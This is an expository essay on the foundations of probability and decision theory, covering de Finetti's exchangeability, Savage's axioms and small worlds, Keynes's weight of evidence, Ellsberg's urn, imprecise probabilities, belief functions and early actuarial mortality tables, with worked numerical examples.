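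Binmore also objects to the requirement that a person take either side of any bet, and wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound by it. The manager could avoid losing £3 by refusing to trade, but the valuations would still be inconsistent. A ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain are together worth exactly £1, so valuing each at 60p means valuing a certain £1 at £1.20. Ramsey moved towards this defence of the theory in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaced his earlier psychological account of degrees of belief with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

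### Unknown frequencies without a second meaning

If a probability is only a degree of belief, it is not obvious what the manager means by the pump's unknown failure rate. De Finetti answered with exchangeability, an idea he had worked out between 1928 and 1930. A person regards a series of events as exchangeable if the probability they give to any particular sequence of results depends on how many results of each kind it contains but not on their order. For example, a manager who regards three attempts to start the pump as exchangeable gives the same probability to a single failure on the first attempt as to a single failure on the last. De Finetti originally called such events "equivalent". The translation of his lectures, *Foresight* (1992), uses "exchangeable", a word the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed.

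De Finetti proved that if a person regards an unlimited series of starts as exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of n starts with k failures has the form

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

Here θ is a possible failure rate and F is a distribution of belief over those rates. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes the result as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. The person's beliefs are the same as if they thought someone was repeatedly tossing a single coin of unknown bias θ.

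For the manager's beliefs about the relay, F puts weight 0.1 on a failure rate of 0.02 and weight 0.9 on a rate of 0.001, so the integral becomes a sum. It gives the same 0.0029 as before for a failure on the first start, and 0.1 × 0.02² + 0.9 × 0.001², or about 0.000041, for failures on both of the first two. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a probability of 0.014 for a second failure after a first, which matches the result from Bayes' theorem. If the manager had regarded the starts as independent, the probability of another failure would still have been 0.0029 after the first.

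A frequentist would call θ the real probability and F an opinion about it. De Finetti's proof instead starts from degrees of belief about observable starts, assumes only that their order doesn't matter, and derives θ and F from those beliefs. The manager can therefore talk about an unknown failure rate, and revise beliefs about it as the tests come in, without using "probability" in a second sense. The proof shows that someone who doubts that the pump has a true failure rate can make the same calculations as a frequentist, but it doesn't refute the frequentist's view that the pump has one.

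The formula needs a series that could continue without limit. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn that contains one red ball and one white, without putting the first back. The orders red-white and white-red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of biased coins could produce them, because any coin has some chance of landing the same way twice, and the two draws can never be the same color.

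Exchangeability is itself a judgment. A manager who thinks cold weather makes failures more likely cannot treat winter and summer starts as interchangeable, and has to put them in separate series. The manager therefore still has to choose a reference class, by judging which events are interchangeable.

### Savage's acts and axioms

Savage wanted a theory of what to do as well as what to believe. He defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, a man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette. He offers to finish making it and has to decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. The table lists Savage's consequences, with invented utilities in brackets to show how much the man values each one.

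| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

The expected utility of an act f is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

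EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

If the egg is rotten with probability 0.05, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 9.5, breaking it into the saucer 8.9 and throwing it away 7.05. The saucer is the best choice when the probability is between 1/8 and 2/3, and throwing the egg away is best above 2/3.

Savage derived these probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, for which he proposed seven axioms. One requires the person to rank all acts consistently. Another requires that the person's ranking of two events by probability not depend on the prize. Someone who would rather win a car if it rains than if it snows should also prefer to win money if it rains. A third requires that the world can be divided into events as improbable as anyone likes. Savage proved that a person who satisfies all seven axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a unique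 set of probabilities and a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. The theorem requires no records of similar events.

The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some states, that shared consequence should not affect the choice between them. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this principle using a lottery with 100 tickets. People first choose between $500,000 whichever ticket comes up and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on the rest. Many take the certain $500,000. They then face the same choice, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of them switch to the gamble. Switching violates the principle because the two choices differ only in what both options pay on tickets 12 to 100.

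Binmore reports that Savage himself gave inconsistent answers and revised them once someone pointed this out. Savage accepted that many of his theory's predictions about behaviour are plainly false, but thought the theory could still guide people who want to be consistent. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, replied that the case for the axioms can't be separated from how people actually choose, because it relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

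### One decision for a whole life

Savage compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposite approach to "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan. The man with the eggs chooses something like "use the bowl, and if that ruins the omelette, take the family to a restaurant", rather than just the bowl.

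Taken to its limit, Savage's theory requires a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life, with every detail settled for every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do it, and added that people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. In practice, they have to apply the theory to small worlds, which are simplified sets of possibilities for single decisions. Savage could not state general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice might always depend on judgment and experience.

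Savage compared a small world with a grand world, which contains every distinction that could matter to the person. A small world leaves out some of these distinctions but still covers every state. If the grand world is a dozen eggs and the small world is the only brown egg among them, the small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" contains 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the dozen, one for each combination of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

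Small worlds also simplify consequences. Savage's character Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. The small world treats these as three certain outcomes, but the convertible will be worth its drawbacks only if Jones takes the long holiday he hopes for in a warm region. He may regret buying either car if someone in his family falls ill. A consequence in the small world is therefore an uncertain act in the grand world.

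### A small world with the wrong probabilities

This simplification can distort probabilities. To add invented numbers to Jones's case, suppose he gives his holiday a probability of 0.5. The convertible is worth 3 to him if he goes and 1 if he doesn't, for an average of 2. He can choose one of two free lottery tickets. The first wins the convertible if he goes on holiday. The second wins it if a fair wheel with 60 per cent of its rim coloured red stops on red.

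The first ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to Jones and the second is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so he takes the first. He would be indifferent between them only if red covered 75 per cent of the rim. Someone who treated the convertible as a prize with a fixed value would conclude that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.75. As long as the convertible is the only prize, all of Jones's choices can satisfy the axioms and be consistent with this wrong probability.

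Savage gave a general version of this case. Let the grand world be a square with sides of length 1, in which each region's probability is its area. The small world records only how far across the square a point is, so each of its states is a vertical line. The available prizes are nothing and multiples of one prize, whose value h(x, y) is positive but varies from point to point. The small-world probabilities then have the density

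q(x) = ∫₀¹ h(x, y) dy / ∫₀¹∫₀¹ h(x, y) dx dy.

For instance, if h(x, y) = 2x, then q(x) = 2x. The right half of the square has a probability of 1/2 in the grand world but 3/4 in the small one, because the small-world probability also includes the prize's higher value there. Savage called a small world that satisfies the axioms a pseudo-microcosm. He called it a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also match those of the grand world.

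Jones still chooses the right ticket with the wrong number, because multiplying 0.75 by the convertible's average value of 2 gives 1.5, which is what the first ticket is worth to him. But he would mislead a travel agent if he said there was a 75 per cent chance of the holiday. A number that fits one person's decisions can therefore be a poor guide for other purposes.

A second kind of prize can reveal the problem. If $1,000 is worth 2 to Jones with or without the holiday, a ticket that pays it when the holiday takes place is worth 1, and one that pays it when the wheel stops on red is worth 1.2. Jones now prefers to bet on the wheel. His ranking of the two events depends on the prize, which violates one of the axioms. Savage showed that the small-world probabilities are correct if the axioms hold and at least two prizes have different values that stay the same in every grand-world state.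 But a person would have to know a good deal about the grand world to know that a prize's value never varies. Savage thought people were unlikely to be fooled in this way, yet he considered the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

### Whether small worlds confine the theory

Binmore thinks the theory belongs only in small worlds. In his view, people reach consistent probabilities by asking what they would believe after each possible piece of news and adjusting their first impressions until the answers fit together. They can finish this only if they can foresee the news. In science, nobody can guess which sets of possibilities future researchers will consider reasonable. Binmore accepts the theory's use in games, whose rules list the possible moves, and in statistics when similar starting probabilities have worked well in similar cases.

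Savage used "utterly ridiculous" to describe the attempt to plan a whole life in detail, but Binmore presents the phrase as Savage's verdict on applying his theory outside small worlds. Savage also wrote that, in principle, using the larger of two worlds does no harm. He regarded small worlds as a practical necessity, and he thought any claim his theory had to realism depended on small decisions working like the single grand decision about how to live. Binmore's argument doesn't depend on the quotation, because people can't check their beliefs against news they haven't imagined.

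Shafer sees a different limit, because he thinks people construct small worlds and calculate expected utility to argue by comparing a decision to a gambler's choice in a game of chance. The comparison may be convincing for some decisions but poor for others, where a different kind of argument may work better. Savage's son returned to his father's two proverbs in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply to *Radical Uncertainty*, John Kay and Mervyn King's long critique of the axiomatic approach.

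Other Bayesians reply that a small-world judgment can be correct or incorrect when compared with a more detailed description. The philosopher James Joyce argued in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that people who rely on such a judgment should be able to regard it as an estimate of what they would conclude after considering more distinctions. He favoured theories like Richard Jeffrey's, in which dividing a possibility into smaller ones doesn't change its value. In such a theory, the convertible is worth 2 to Jones whether he considers it as one prize or averages its values with and without the holiday.

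Jones's case supports this reply, because distinguishing a convertible with the holiday from one without it corrects the 0.75 to 0.5. Joyce's standard explains what it means for a coarse judgment to be wrong, but only someone who has thought of the missing distinction, as Jones has, can apply it.

### Missing possibilities and missing data

This problem differs from a shortage of records. A chess game between two players whom nobody has ever seen play will end in a win for one, a win for the other or a draw. A spectator can give these three results coherent probabilities without any data, and no fourth result is possible however the game unfolds.

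The pump illustrates the opposite problem. Suppose the manager considers only two explanations for its behaviour, a sound relay and a bad one. The pump then fails five times in a row because someone has left the control switch off. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a bad relay from 0.1 to more than 0.9999, and the manager expects the next start to fail with probability 0.02, the rate for a bad relay. A thousand more failures would leave that figure at 0.02, because evidence cannot raise the probability of an explanation that starts at zero. If the manager had given even a 1 in 1,000 chance to the switch being off, the five failures would have made that explanation almost certain.

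A small world in Savage's sense can ignore differences between causes, but it still covers every case. One that contains only "the pump starts" and "the pump fails" includes failures caused by the switch. The manager's list of relays is not a small world in this sense because it leaves out the switch. Savage thought such an omission reasonable only if the person regards the omitted possibility as virtually impossible. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) uses "large world" for situations in which people don't anticipate everything relevant, and considers ways of learning that allow for new concepts. Risk analysts sometimes reserve a residual category for scenarios nobody has thought of, though it is hard to say what evidence such a category would predict.

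A manager who listed no causes could make a better forecast here than the one with the incomplete list. If the manager treats the starts as exchangeable and every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, the probability of another failure after five in a row is 6/7. That is much better than 0.02, but it gives the manager no reason to check the switch.

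## Weight of evidence and probabilities without numbers

A person who satisfies Savage's axioms has an exact probability for every event, however little they know about it. One objection is that some evidence does not determine a number. Another is that even a correct number does not show how much evidence it is based on. The economist John Maynard Keynes raised both in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He took a probability to be a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, namely how strongly the evidence makes it rational to believe the conclusion. Carnap's probability₁ is a similar idea.

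### Underwriters and a missing ship

Keynes argued that Lloyd's of London's willingness to quote a price for insuring almost anything did not show that every probability has a number, because a price shows only that the underwriter thinks the probability is lower than that. In August 1912, Lloyd's quoted 60 per cent for a policy that paid out if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election, 30 per cent for William Taft and 20 per cent for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110 per cent, so they can't all be probabilities. An underwriter who sold equal amounts of all three policies would make 10 per cent whichever of the three men won, without having estimated anyone's chances. Heavy demand for one policy would also raise its rate without changing the probability.

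Keynes's other example was the *Waratah*, a steamship that disappeared off South Africa in 1909. While she was overdue, underwriters quoted reinsurance rates on her. The rates rose as time passed and fell when ships left to search for her. They rose again when someone found nameless wreckage, and fell when people remembered a ship that, thirty years earlier, had drifted for two months without serious damage. Keynes mentioned quotations of 75, 83 and 78 per cent, but thought the figures were arbitrary within wide limits. Each piece of news was a reason to raise or lower the rate, but not by any particular amount.

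Keynes argued that new statistical evidence gives a new probability and does not reveal an existing one that was unknown. Statistics on overdue ships might have supplied an exact probability that the *Waratah* was lost, but this would differ from the probability given only the wreckage and the old story. This follows if probability is a relation to evidence, but a frequentist would not accept that premise.

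A 1911 court case shows how leaving out evidence can produce a numerical probability. Readers of the *Daily Express* had voted for fifty finalists in a beauty contest, and Seymour Hicks was to choose twelve of them for theatrical engagements. One finalist sued because she had not had a fair opportunity to attend the selection. A judge in the Court of Appeal estimated the average chance of success at about one in four. Keynes pointed out that this ignored Hicks's personal taste and the woman's first place in her district, which gave her a better chance than finalists who had not come first in theirs. He described the result as rough justice. The court could give an exact number only by ignoring these facts, because nobody could say how much either should change the figure.

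### Probabilities that nobody can rank

Cournot had refused to put numbers on his philosophical probabilities, and Keynes also claimed that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. Suppose three sets of experiments each support a different generalisation. The first set contains the most experiments, the second varies the irrelevant conditions most carefully, and the third supports the widest generalisation. Keynes thought the question of which generalisation was the most probable had no answer.

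Keynes explained this by defining when one probability is greater than another. Every probability lies on some path from impossibility to certainty, and the greater of two probabilities is the one that lies between the other and certainty. If no single path runs through both, neither is greater and they are not equal. He compared this with similarity. A book bound in red morocco leather resembles both a book in blue morocco and a book in red calf, but there may be no fact about which it resembles more.

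Numerical probabilities all lie on one path, but a probability on another path can still be greater or less than some of them. For example, the loss of the *Waratah* might have been more probable than a coin landing heads and less probable than drawing a white ball from an urn in which 99 of the 100 balls are white. Keynes warned that people who can place a probability between two numbers tend to assume that it must have a number too.

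Keynes held that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely as not. A walker can then reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a way to distinguish being unable to rank the two outcomes from thinking them equally likely. The walker is offered a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. Adding a penny to one prize should settle the choice if the walker thinks the outcomes equally likely, but may make no difference if the walker cannot rank them.

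### Ramsey's objection

Keynes thought people could perceive his logical relations, at least in some cases. Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability", said he did not perceive them and suspected that others didn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two statements. Even for statements as simple as "this is red" and "that is red", nobody claims to be sure how probable the first makes the second. Yet people agree on the laws for combining probabilities. Ramsey found this odd, as if everyone knew the laws of geometry but nobody could tell whether a particular object was round or square.

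This is a serious objection to Keynes's probability relations, but it weakens his examples less. If nobody can perceive how probable the wreckage made the loss of the *Waratah*, there is more reason to doubt that 83 per cent was the right rate. Ramsey measured belief by the bets a person will accept, which gives a single number only if the person will buy and sell at the same price. An underwriter might sell cover on the *Waratah* at 83 per cent, buy it at 60 and refuse to trade at any price in between. In his 1931 review of Ramsey's essays, Keynes conceded much of the point about logic, but he did not think Ramsey had explained what makes a degree of belief rational.

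### Peirce's two numbers

Keynes's concept of weight applies even when everyone agrees on a number. The weight of a conclusion is the amount of evidence it rests on. Keynes held that new relevant evidence always increases this weight, though it can raise or lower the conclusion's probability. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) quotes his advice there not to give much weight to "very uncertain" matters, which he distinguished in a footnote from very improbable ones.

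The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had made a similar point in 1878. Suppose someone hides one bean from a large bag of black and white beans, and we judge its colour by drawing others, putting each one back. If the first two draws give one white bean and one black, the chance that the hidden bean is black seems about even. If a thousand draws give about half of each colour, the chance still seems even, but we have far more reason to be confident. Peirce concluded that a belief needs two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. Knight's estimates involve a comparable second judgement, about how far to trust the estimate. Keynes probably did not get the idea from Peirce, since he wrote that he knew of only two people who had explicitly raised the question, Alexius Meinong and A. Nitsche.

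Peirce also compared twenty draws that all give black beans with 2,000 draws that give 1,010 black and 990 white. Black is ahead by twenty in both cases, so someone who subtracted the reasons against black from the reasons for it would be equally confident in both, which is clearly wrong. Keynes later wrote, as a metaphor, that probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence and weight measures the sum. Peirce's example shows that the metaphor cannot be exact, because probability depends on the sum as well as the difference.

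### Weight as the spread of a distribution

A Bayesian can account for much of this with one probability distribution. Suppose that two people each give a probability of 0.5 to success on the next trial of some process. The first treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The second is almost sure that the rate is between 0.45 and 0.55, and has beliefs that follow a Beta(500, 500) distribution, a narrow bell-shaped curve centred on 0.5. For any Beta(a, b) distribution, the probability of success after s successes in n trials is

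P(success) = (a + s) / (a + b + n).

The first person's uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1). If the next trial succeeds, the first person's probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, or 0.667, and the second person's rises from 500/1,000 to 501/1,001, or 0.5005. The two would have paid the same price for a bet on the first trial, but they had different evidence. On this view, Peirce's second number is the spread of the distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.29 for the first person and 0.016 for the second.

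The spread also helps show when weight should affect a decision, a question that troubled Keynes. He could hardly think of a clear example. He thought that people with little knowledge should often get more before acting, but saw no principle for when to stop. Suppose each person may watch one trial before deciding whether to stake £1 at even odds on success in the next. The first person has an even chance of seeing a success, and would then expect to gain 33p from the bet, so watching is worth about 17p. For the second person it is worth about a twentieth of a penny. Each should keep watching as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

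Spread is still not quite the same as weight. Keynes considered a measure of spread called the probable error and observed that evidence can make it larger. This happens to the plant manager. With a 0.1 chance of a bad relay, the standard deviation of the manager's distribution for the pump's failure rate is 0.0057. After the pump fails once, the manager has more evidence, but the standard deviation rises to 0.0088 because the manager is now much less sure which kind of relay the pump has.

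A more basic difficulty is that these distributions describe a rate, and so presuppose repeatable trials. The *Waratah* was lost only once, so her case has no proportion to estimate, unlike a bag of beans. Someone could put her in a series with other overdue ships, but would have to judge which ships belonged in it. Without such a series, no distribution of rates underlies a probability of 0.78 that she has sunk. A Bayesian could instead ask how much particular news, such as the discovery of an empty lifeboat, would change the 0.78. This requires no rate, but the answer depends on which news the person thinks of.

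Keynes and Peirce also disliked the uniform starting point. Keynes called it absurd to give odds of 2 to 1 on a generalisation after a single instance. Those odds, a probability of 2/3, apply only to the next trial, however. The same uniform distribution gives zero probability to the generalisation that an unlimited series of trials will all succeed, however many have succeeded so far. Peirce objected to treating ignorance as an even chance. We know nothing about the hair colour of the inhabitants of Saturn, so by that rule the chance that it falls in any given patch of a colour chart is 1/2. Two separate patches then have a chance of 1/2 each, so a larger patch containing both should have a chance of at least 1, but the rule gives it 1/2 as well.

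### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to care about the weight of evidence even though they will learn nothing more before the bet is settled. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and $100 if it is black. They then choose between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow.

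Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. If r, b and y are their probabilities for the three colours, the first choice requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No probabilities fit both choices. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball pays the same under both options in each pair. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself had made such choices when Ellsberg last tested him.

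Ellsberg proposed that people combine their best estimate with the worst result they consider reasonably possible. Suppose someone's best estimate is 1/3 for each colour, and they give this estimate a quarter of the weight and the worst case three quarters. A bet on red is worth $33 to them, because its probability is known. A bet on black is worth only $8, because in the worst case there are no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth $42 and "black or yellow" $67, which produces the common pattern of choices. The published version of Ellsberg's thesis has a section titled "Vagueness, Confidence, and the Weight of Arguments", which links it to Keynes's chapter "The Weight of Arguments".

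Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest another possible reason for these choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People may suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, as they often should outside a laboratory. The encyclopedia also cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than researchers usually suppose. Ellsberg's choices show that thoughtful people can knowingly reject Savage's rule, but for these reasons they are not conclusive evidence that a rational person should do without exact probabilities.

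### Sets of probabilities and dilation

One way to represent beliefs about this urn is to use a set of probability functions. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. Every member gives red a probability of 1/3, and their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3. When evidence arrives, each member updates in the usual way. The ends of the range can also serve as prices. The lower end is the most a cautious person would pay for a £1 ticket on black, and the upper end is the least they would sell one for, as with the underwriter who would not trade between 60 and 83 per cent.

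Levi distinguished people who have an exact opinion but can't state it from people who have no exact opinion. Only the second group's opinions need to be represented by a set of probabilities. For the first group, an interval would describe the difficulty of measuring the belief.

Sets can behave strangely when people learn something. Suppose that an urn contains black and yellow balls in unknown proportions, so that the probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone draws a ball, tosses a fair coin and looks at both in secret. They then announce "match" if they see heads and black or tails and yellow, and "no match" otherwise. Before the announcement, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the share of black balls is x,

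P(heads | match) = (x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x.

The new probability of heads is x after "match" and 1 − x after "no match". Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of heads could be too, whichever announcement is made. This widening is called dilation, and here it is certain to happen. A cautious person who would pay 40p for a £1 ticket on heads before the announcement would pay nothing after it, and so might prefer not to hear it.

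This is less strange than it looks, because after hearing "match", a bet on heads is also a bet on black, and the person had no definite price for black to begin with. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just an artefact of using sets. It is still awkward for anyone who thinks free information should never make a decision harder.

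Sets can also make learning impossible. Suppose a person who knows nothing about a process includes every Beta distribution in the set. After 100 successes in a row, the member that started with Beta(1, 1,000,000) still gives success a probability of about 0.0001, and others give it even less. The lower end of the range stays at 0 however long the run of successes. This problem is called belief inertia. The philosopher Nicholas Smith considers it, along with dilation, when comparing sets of probabilities with belief functions, a different theory of evidence. A person can avoid inertia by excluding the extreme distributions, but then has to decide which ones are too extreme.

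Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defends a version of the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight as 1 minus the width of the probability interval. Suppose that 10 of the 100 tickets in an urn are blue. The probability of drawing a blue one is exactly 0.1, so the weight is 1. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue tickets is between 0.2 and 1. The interval is now 0.8 wide and the weight falls to 0.2, although we know more than before. Peden concludes that Keynes was wrong to assume that relevant evidence always adds weight. It seems clearer to say that the amount of evidence has increased and that it now supports a less precise answer. The Court of Appeal, by contrast, got a precise answer by using less evidence.

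### Belief functions and a die with hidden faces

Belief functions, which Glenn Shafer developed in a book of 1976 from earlier work by Dempster, let evidence support a group of possibilities without dividing that support among them. Each group B receives a share m(B) of the total, and the shares add up to 1. Two numbers then describe any proposition A:

Belief(A) = the sum of m(B) over every group B that lies wholly inside A

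Plausibility(A) = 1 − Belief(not A).

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain belief and plausibility. We have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6 and belief in a blank is 2/6. The remaining 3/6 goes to "star or blank", because the hidden faces could be either. The plausibility of a star is 1 minus the belief in a blank, or 4/6. If there were no hidden faces, belief and plausibility would be equal, and both would be the ordinary probability.

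Lohn also gives a single probability of 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. This assumes that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. If each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability is 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 5/12. Someone who treats the faces as exchangeable and starts with a uniform distribution will give each hidden face a 2/5 chance of a star, which makes the probability 11/30. All three figures lie between 1/6 and 4/6, and we can't tell from what we have seen which one is right.

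In general, Lohn's single probability is the belief for a proposition divided by the sum of the beliefs for and against it. A belief of 0.25 for and 0.75 against gives 0.25. So does a belief of 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 left for ignorance. Peirce wanted a second number to express the difference between these two cases.

Belief functions are less satisfactory when sources conflict. In another of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses one suspect, and a witness who is 75 per cent reliable accuses another. An unreliable witness tells us nothing. If the witnesses are independent, the chance that only the first is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the chance that only the second is reliable is 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.6 is the chance that both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one culprit. Dempster's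 rule removes this case and rescales the rest, so belief in the first suspect's guilt is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Another rule, Yager's, treats the 0.6 as ignorance and leaves the belief at 0.2. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with different results is an important shortcoming. Dempster's rule is the natural choice if we are sure that there was one culprit and that the two reliability figures are right. Yager's is the more cautious choice if the conflict makes us doubt those figures.

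For AI risk, Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

### What thin evidence supports

An interval is the best answer for the die, because any single probability depends on a guess about the hidden faces. For the bag of beans, it is better to report a probability together with the number of draws. Even two draws make some proportions of black beans more likely than others, and an interval of possible proportions would not show which are more likely.

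The *Waratah* is a harder case. An underwriter could have put the probability of her loss between 60 and 90 per cent, but the ends of that interval would have been as arbitrary as the single figure of 83, because the news determined neither. Even so, most underwriters would presumably have agreed that by then her loss was more likely than a coin landing heads. Thin evidence usually rules out some numbers, so it seldom justifies saying nothing numerical at all. It more often supports a rough interval, or a single number with an explanation of what is missing. "Low confidence" doesn't explain enough, because it could mean two draws from a bag, three hidden faces or two witnesses who disagree.

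A decision often requires only a rough interval. Anyone who wants only to make money on average should buy a £1 ticket on the star at 10p and refuse one at 80p, whatever is on the hidden faces. At 40p, the evidence does not settle whether to buy. A person who buys at that price because they put the probability at 5/12 is betting on what the hidden faces show.

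## Records, models and judgment in actuarial work

An insurer has to set a price even when there is little evidence. The Lloyd's underwriters Keynes described could do this without estimating any probability. Actuaries, who calculate prices for insurers, try to derive them from death records, mathematical laws, computer models or informed opinion, and often need several of these for one price.

### Halley's table

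In 1693 the English government was selling life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until a named person dies. It charged £7 for each £1 of yearly payment, whatever the person's age. In *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), the astronomer Edmond Halley used five years of births and deaths from Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland, to calculate what such annuities were worth. He rejected London and Dublin because so many of the people who died there had come from elsewhere. Breslau had few migrants, and its 6,193 births nearly matched its 5,869 burials.

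Halley's table lists how many people are alive at each age, including 567 at age 25 and 560 at age 26. The odds that a person of 25 survives the year are therefore 560 to 7, or 80 to 1. These were real figures of the kind that Bernoulli later had to invent.

To value an annuity of £1 a year, Halley multiplied each future payment by the chance that the person would be alive to receive it, reduced it for the interest lost by waiting, and added up the results. If l(x) is the number alive at age x and i is the interest rate,

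value at age x = Σ [l(x + t) / l(x)] × 1/(1 + i)ᵗ, for t = 1, 2, 3, ...

The table lists 142 people at age 70 and 131 at age 71. With interest at 6 per cent, £1 due in a year is worth 94p now, so the first payment is worth 131/142 × 94p, or 87p. The second is worth 75p, and all the payments together are worth £5.32. For a child of ten, the total is £13.44. The government's price of £7 was therefore a bargain for a ten-year-old's life but too high for a 70-year-old's.

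Halley used his own judgment in interpreting the records. Unusually few people had died between the ages of 14 and 17, which he put down to chance. He expected twenty years of data to even this out, and he noted that about 1 per cent of the boys at an English charity school died each year. He also assumed that the population was steady, suggesting that deaths in the emperor's wars might offset the surplus of births.

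This second assumption can do more damage. *On the Construction of Life-Tables*, a later paper in the same journal, objects that no city or country has ever had a constant number of births equal to its deaths. It calls tables on Halley's plan "often exceedingly erroneous" and gives the old Northampton table as an example. A growing town has a larger share of young people than a stable one, so a larger share of its deaths are early. A table built only from ages at death makes lives there look too short, and an insurer who relies on it will charge too much for life insurance and too little for annuities. A frequency estimate taken from parish records can therefore depend on a model of the population.

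### Gompertz's and Makeham's laws

The mathematician Benjamin Gompertz looked for a rule behind the tables. Gompertz (1825), in *On the Nature of the Function Expressive of the Law*, suggested that death has two causes. One is chance, which strikes young and old alike. The other is deterioration, a growing inability to withstand destruction. If people lose an equal share of their remaining power to resist death in each equal period, the force of mortality, which is the rate of dying at an exact age, grows by a constant ratio:

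μ(x) = Bqˣ.

This formula covers only deterioration. In 1860 the actuary William Makeham showed that several tables did not conform to it and proposed a correction, which he later expressed as an added constant for causes of death that are equally strong at all ages:

μ(x) = A + Bqˣ.

Gompertz's formula could fit a table closely. A French table had 848, 774, 694, 622 and 526 people alive at ages 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55, and his formula gave 848, 773, 694, 612 and 526. It was unclear whether the formula was a causal model or a smooth curve through the data. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Makeham quotes, described it as a deduction from a principle of high probability. Gompertz was more modest, saying that his equation deserved attention because the tables agreed with it, not because of the deduction, and admitting that he had got the hypothesis from the tables.

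Gompertz's own constants count against the causal reading. For a table from Carlisle, they imply that the force of mortality doubles about every 24 years between the ages of 10 and 60, but about every 11 years between 60 and 100. If people lost their resistance at one steady rate, the doubling time should not change. He also fitted his formula to the Northampton table, so a good fit does not even show that the table is right.

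Makeham's constant, A, explains some of the change. The 1892 obituary *The Late William Matthew Makeham* gives A = 0.0061 and B = 0.000093 for a table of insured men, with q about 1.096. At age 30, the force of mortality is 0.0075, and four-fifths of it comes from A, which hides the growth in the part that rises with age. At 70, the force is 0.062, and only a tenth comes from A. The obituary also lists eight applications of the formula in which the growing part doubles every 7.3 to 7.6 years. Makeham concluded that everyone's vital force declines at the same rate.

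That agreement is better evidence of a real process than anything Gompertz had, though several of the eight applications reused the same insurers' records. The larger problem is that all the evidence consists of deaths. Nobody had measured vital force separately from mortality, whereas the designer of the cooling pump could test a relay on its own. The formula was a curve with a plausible causal explanation. The obituary uses both "law of mortality" and "formula of graduation" (a formula for smoothing a table) for the same thing.

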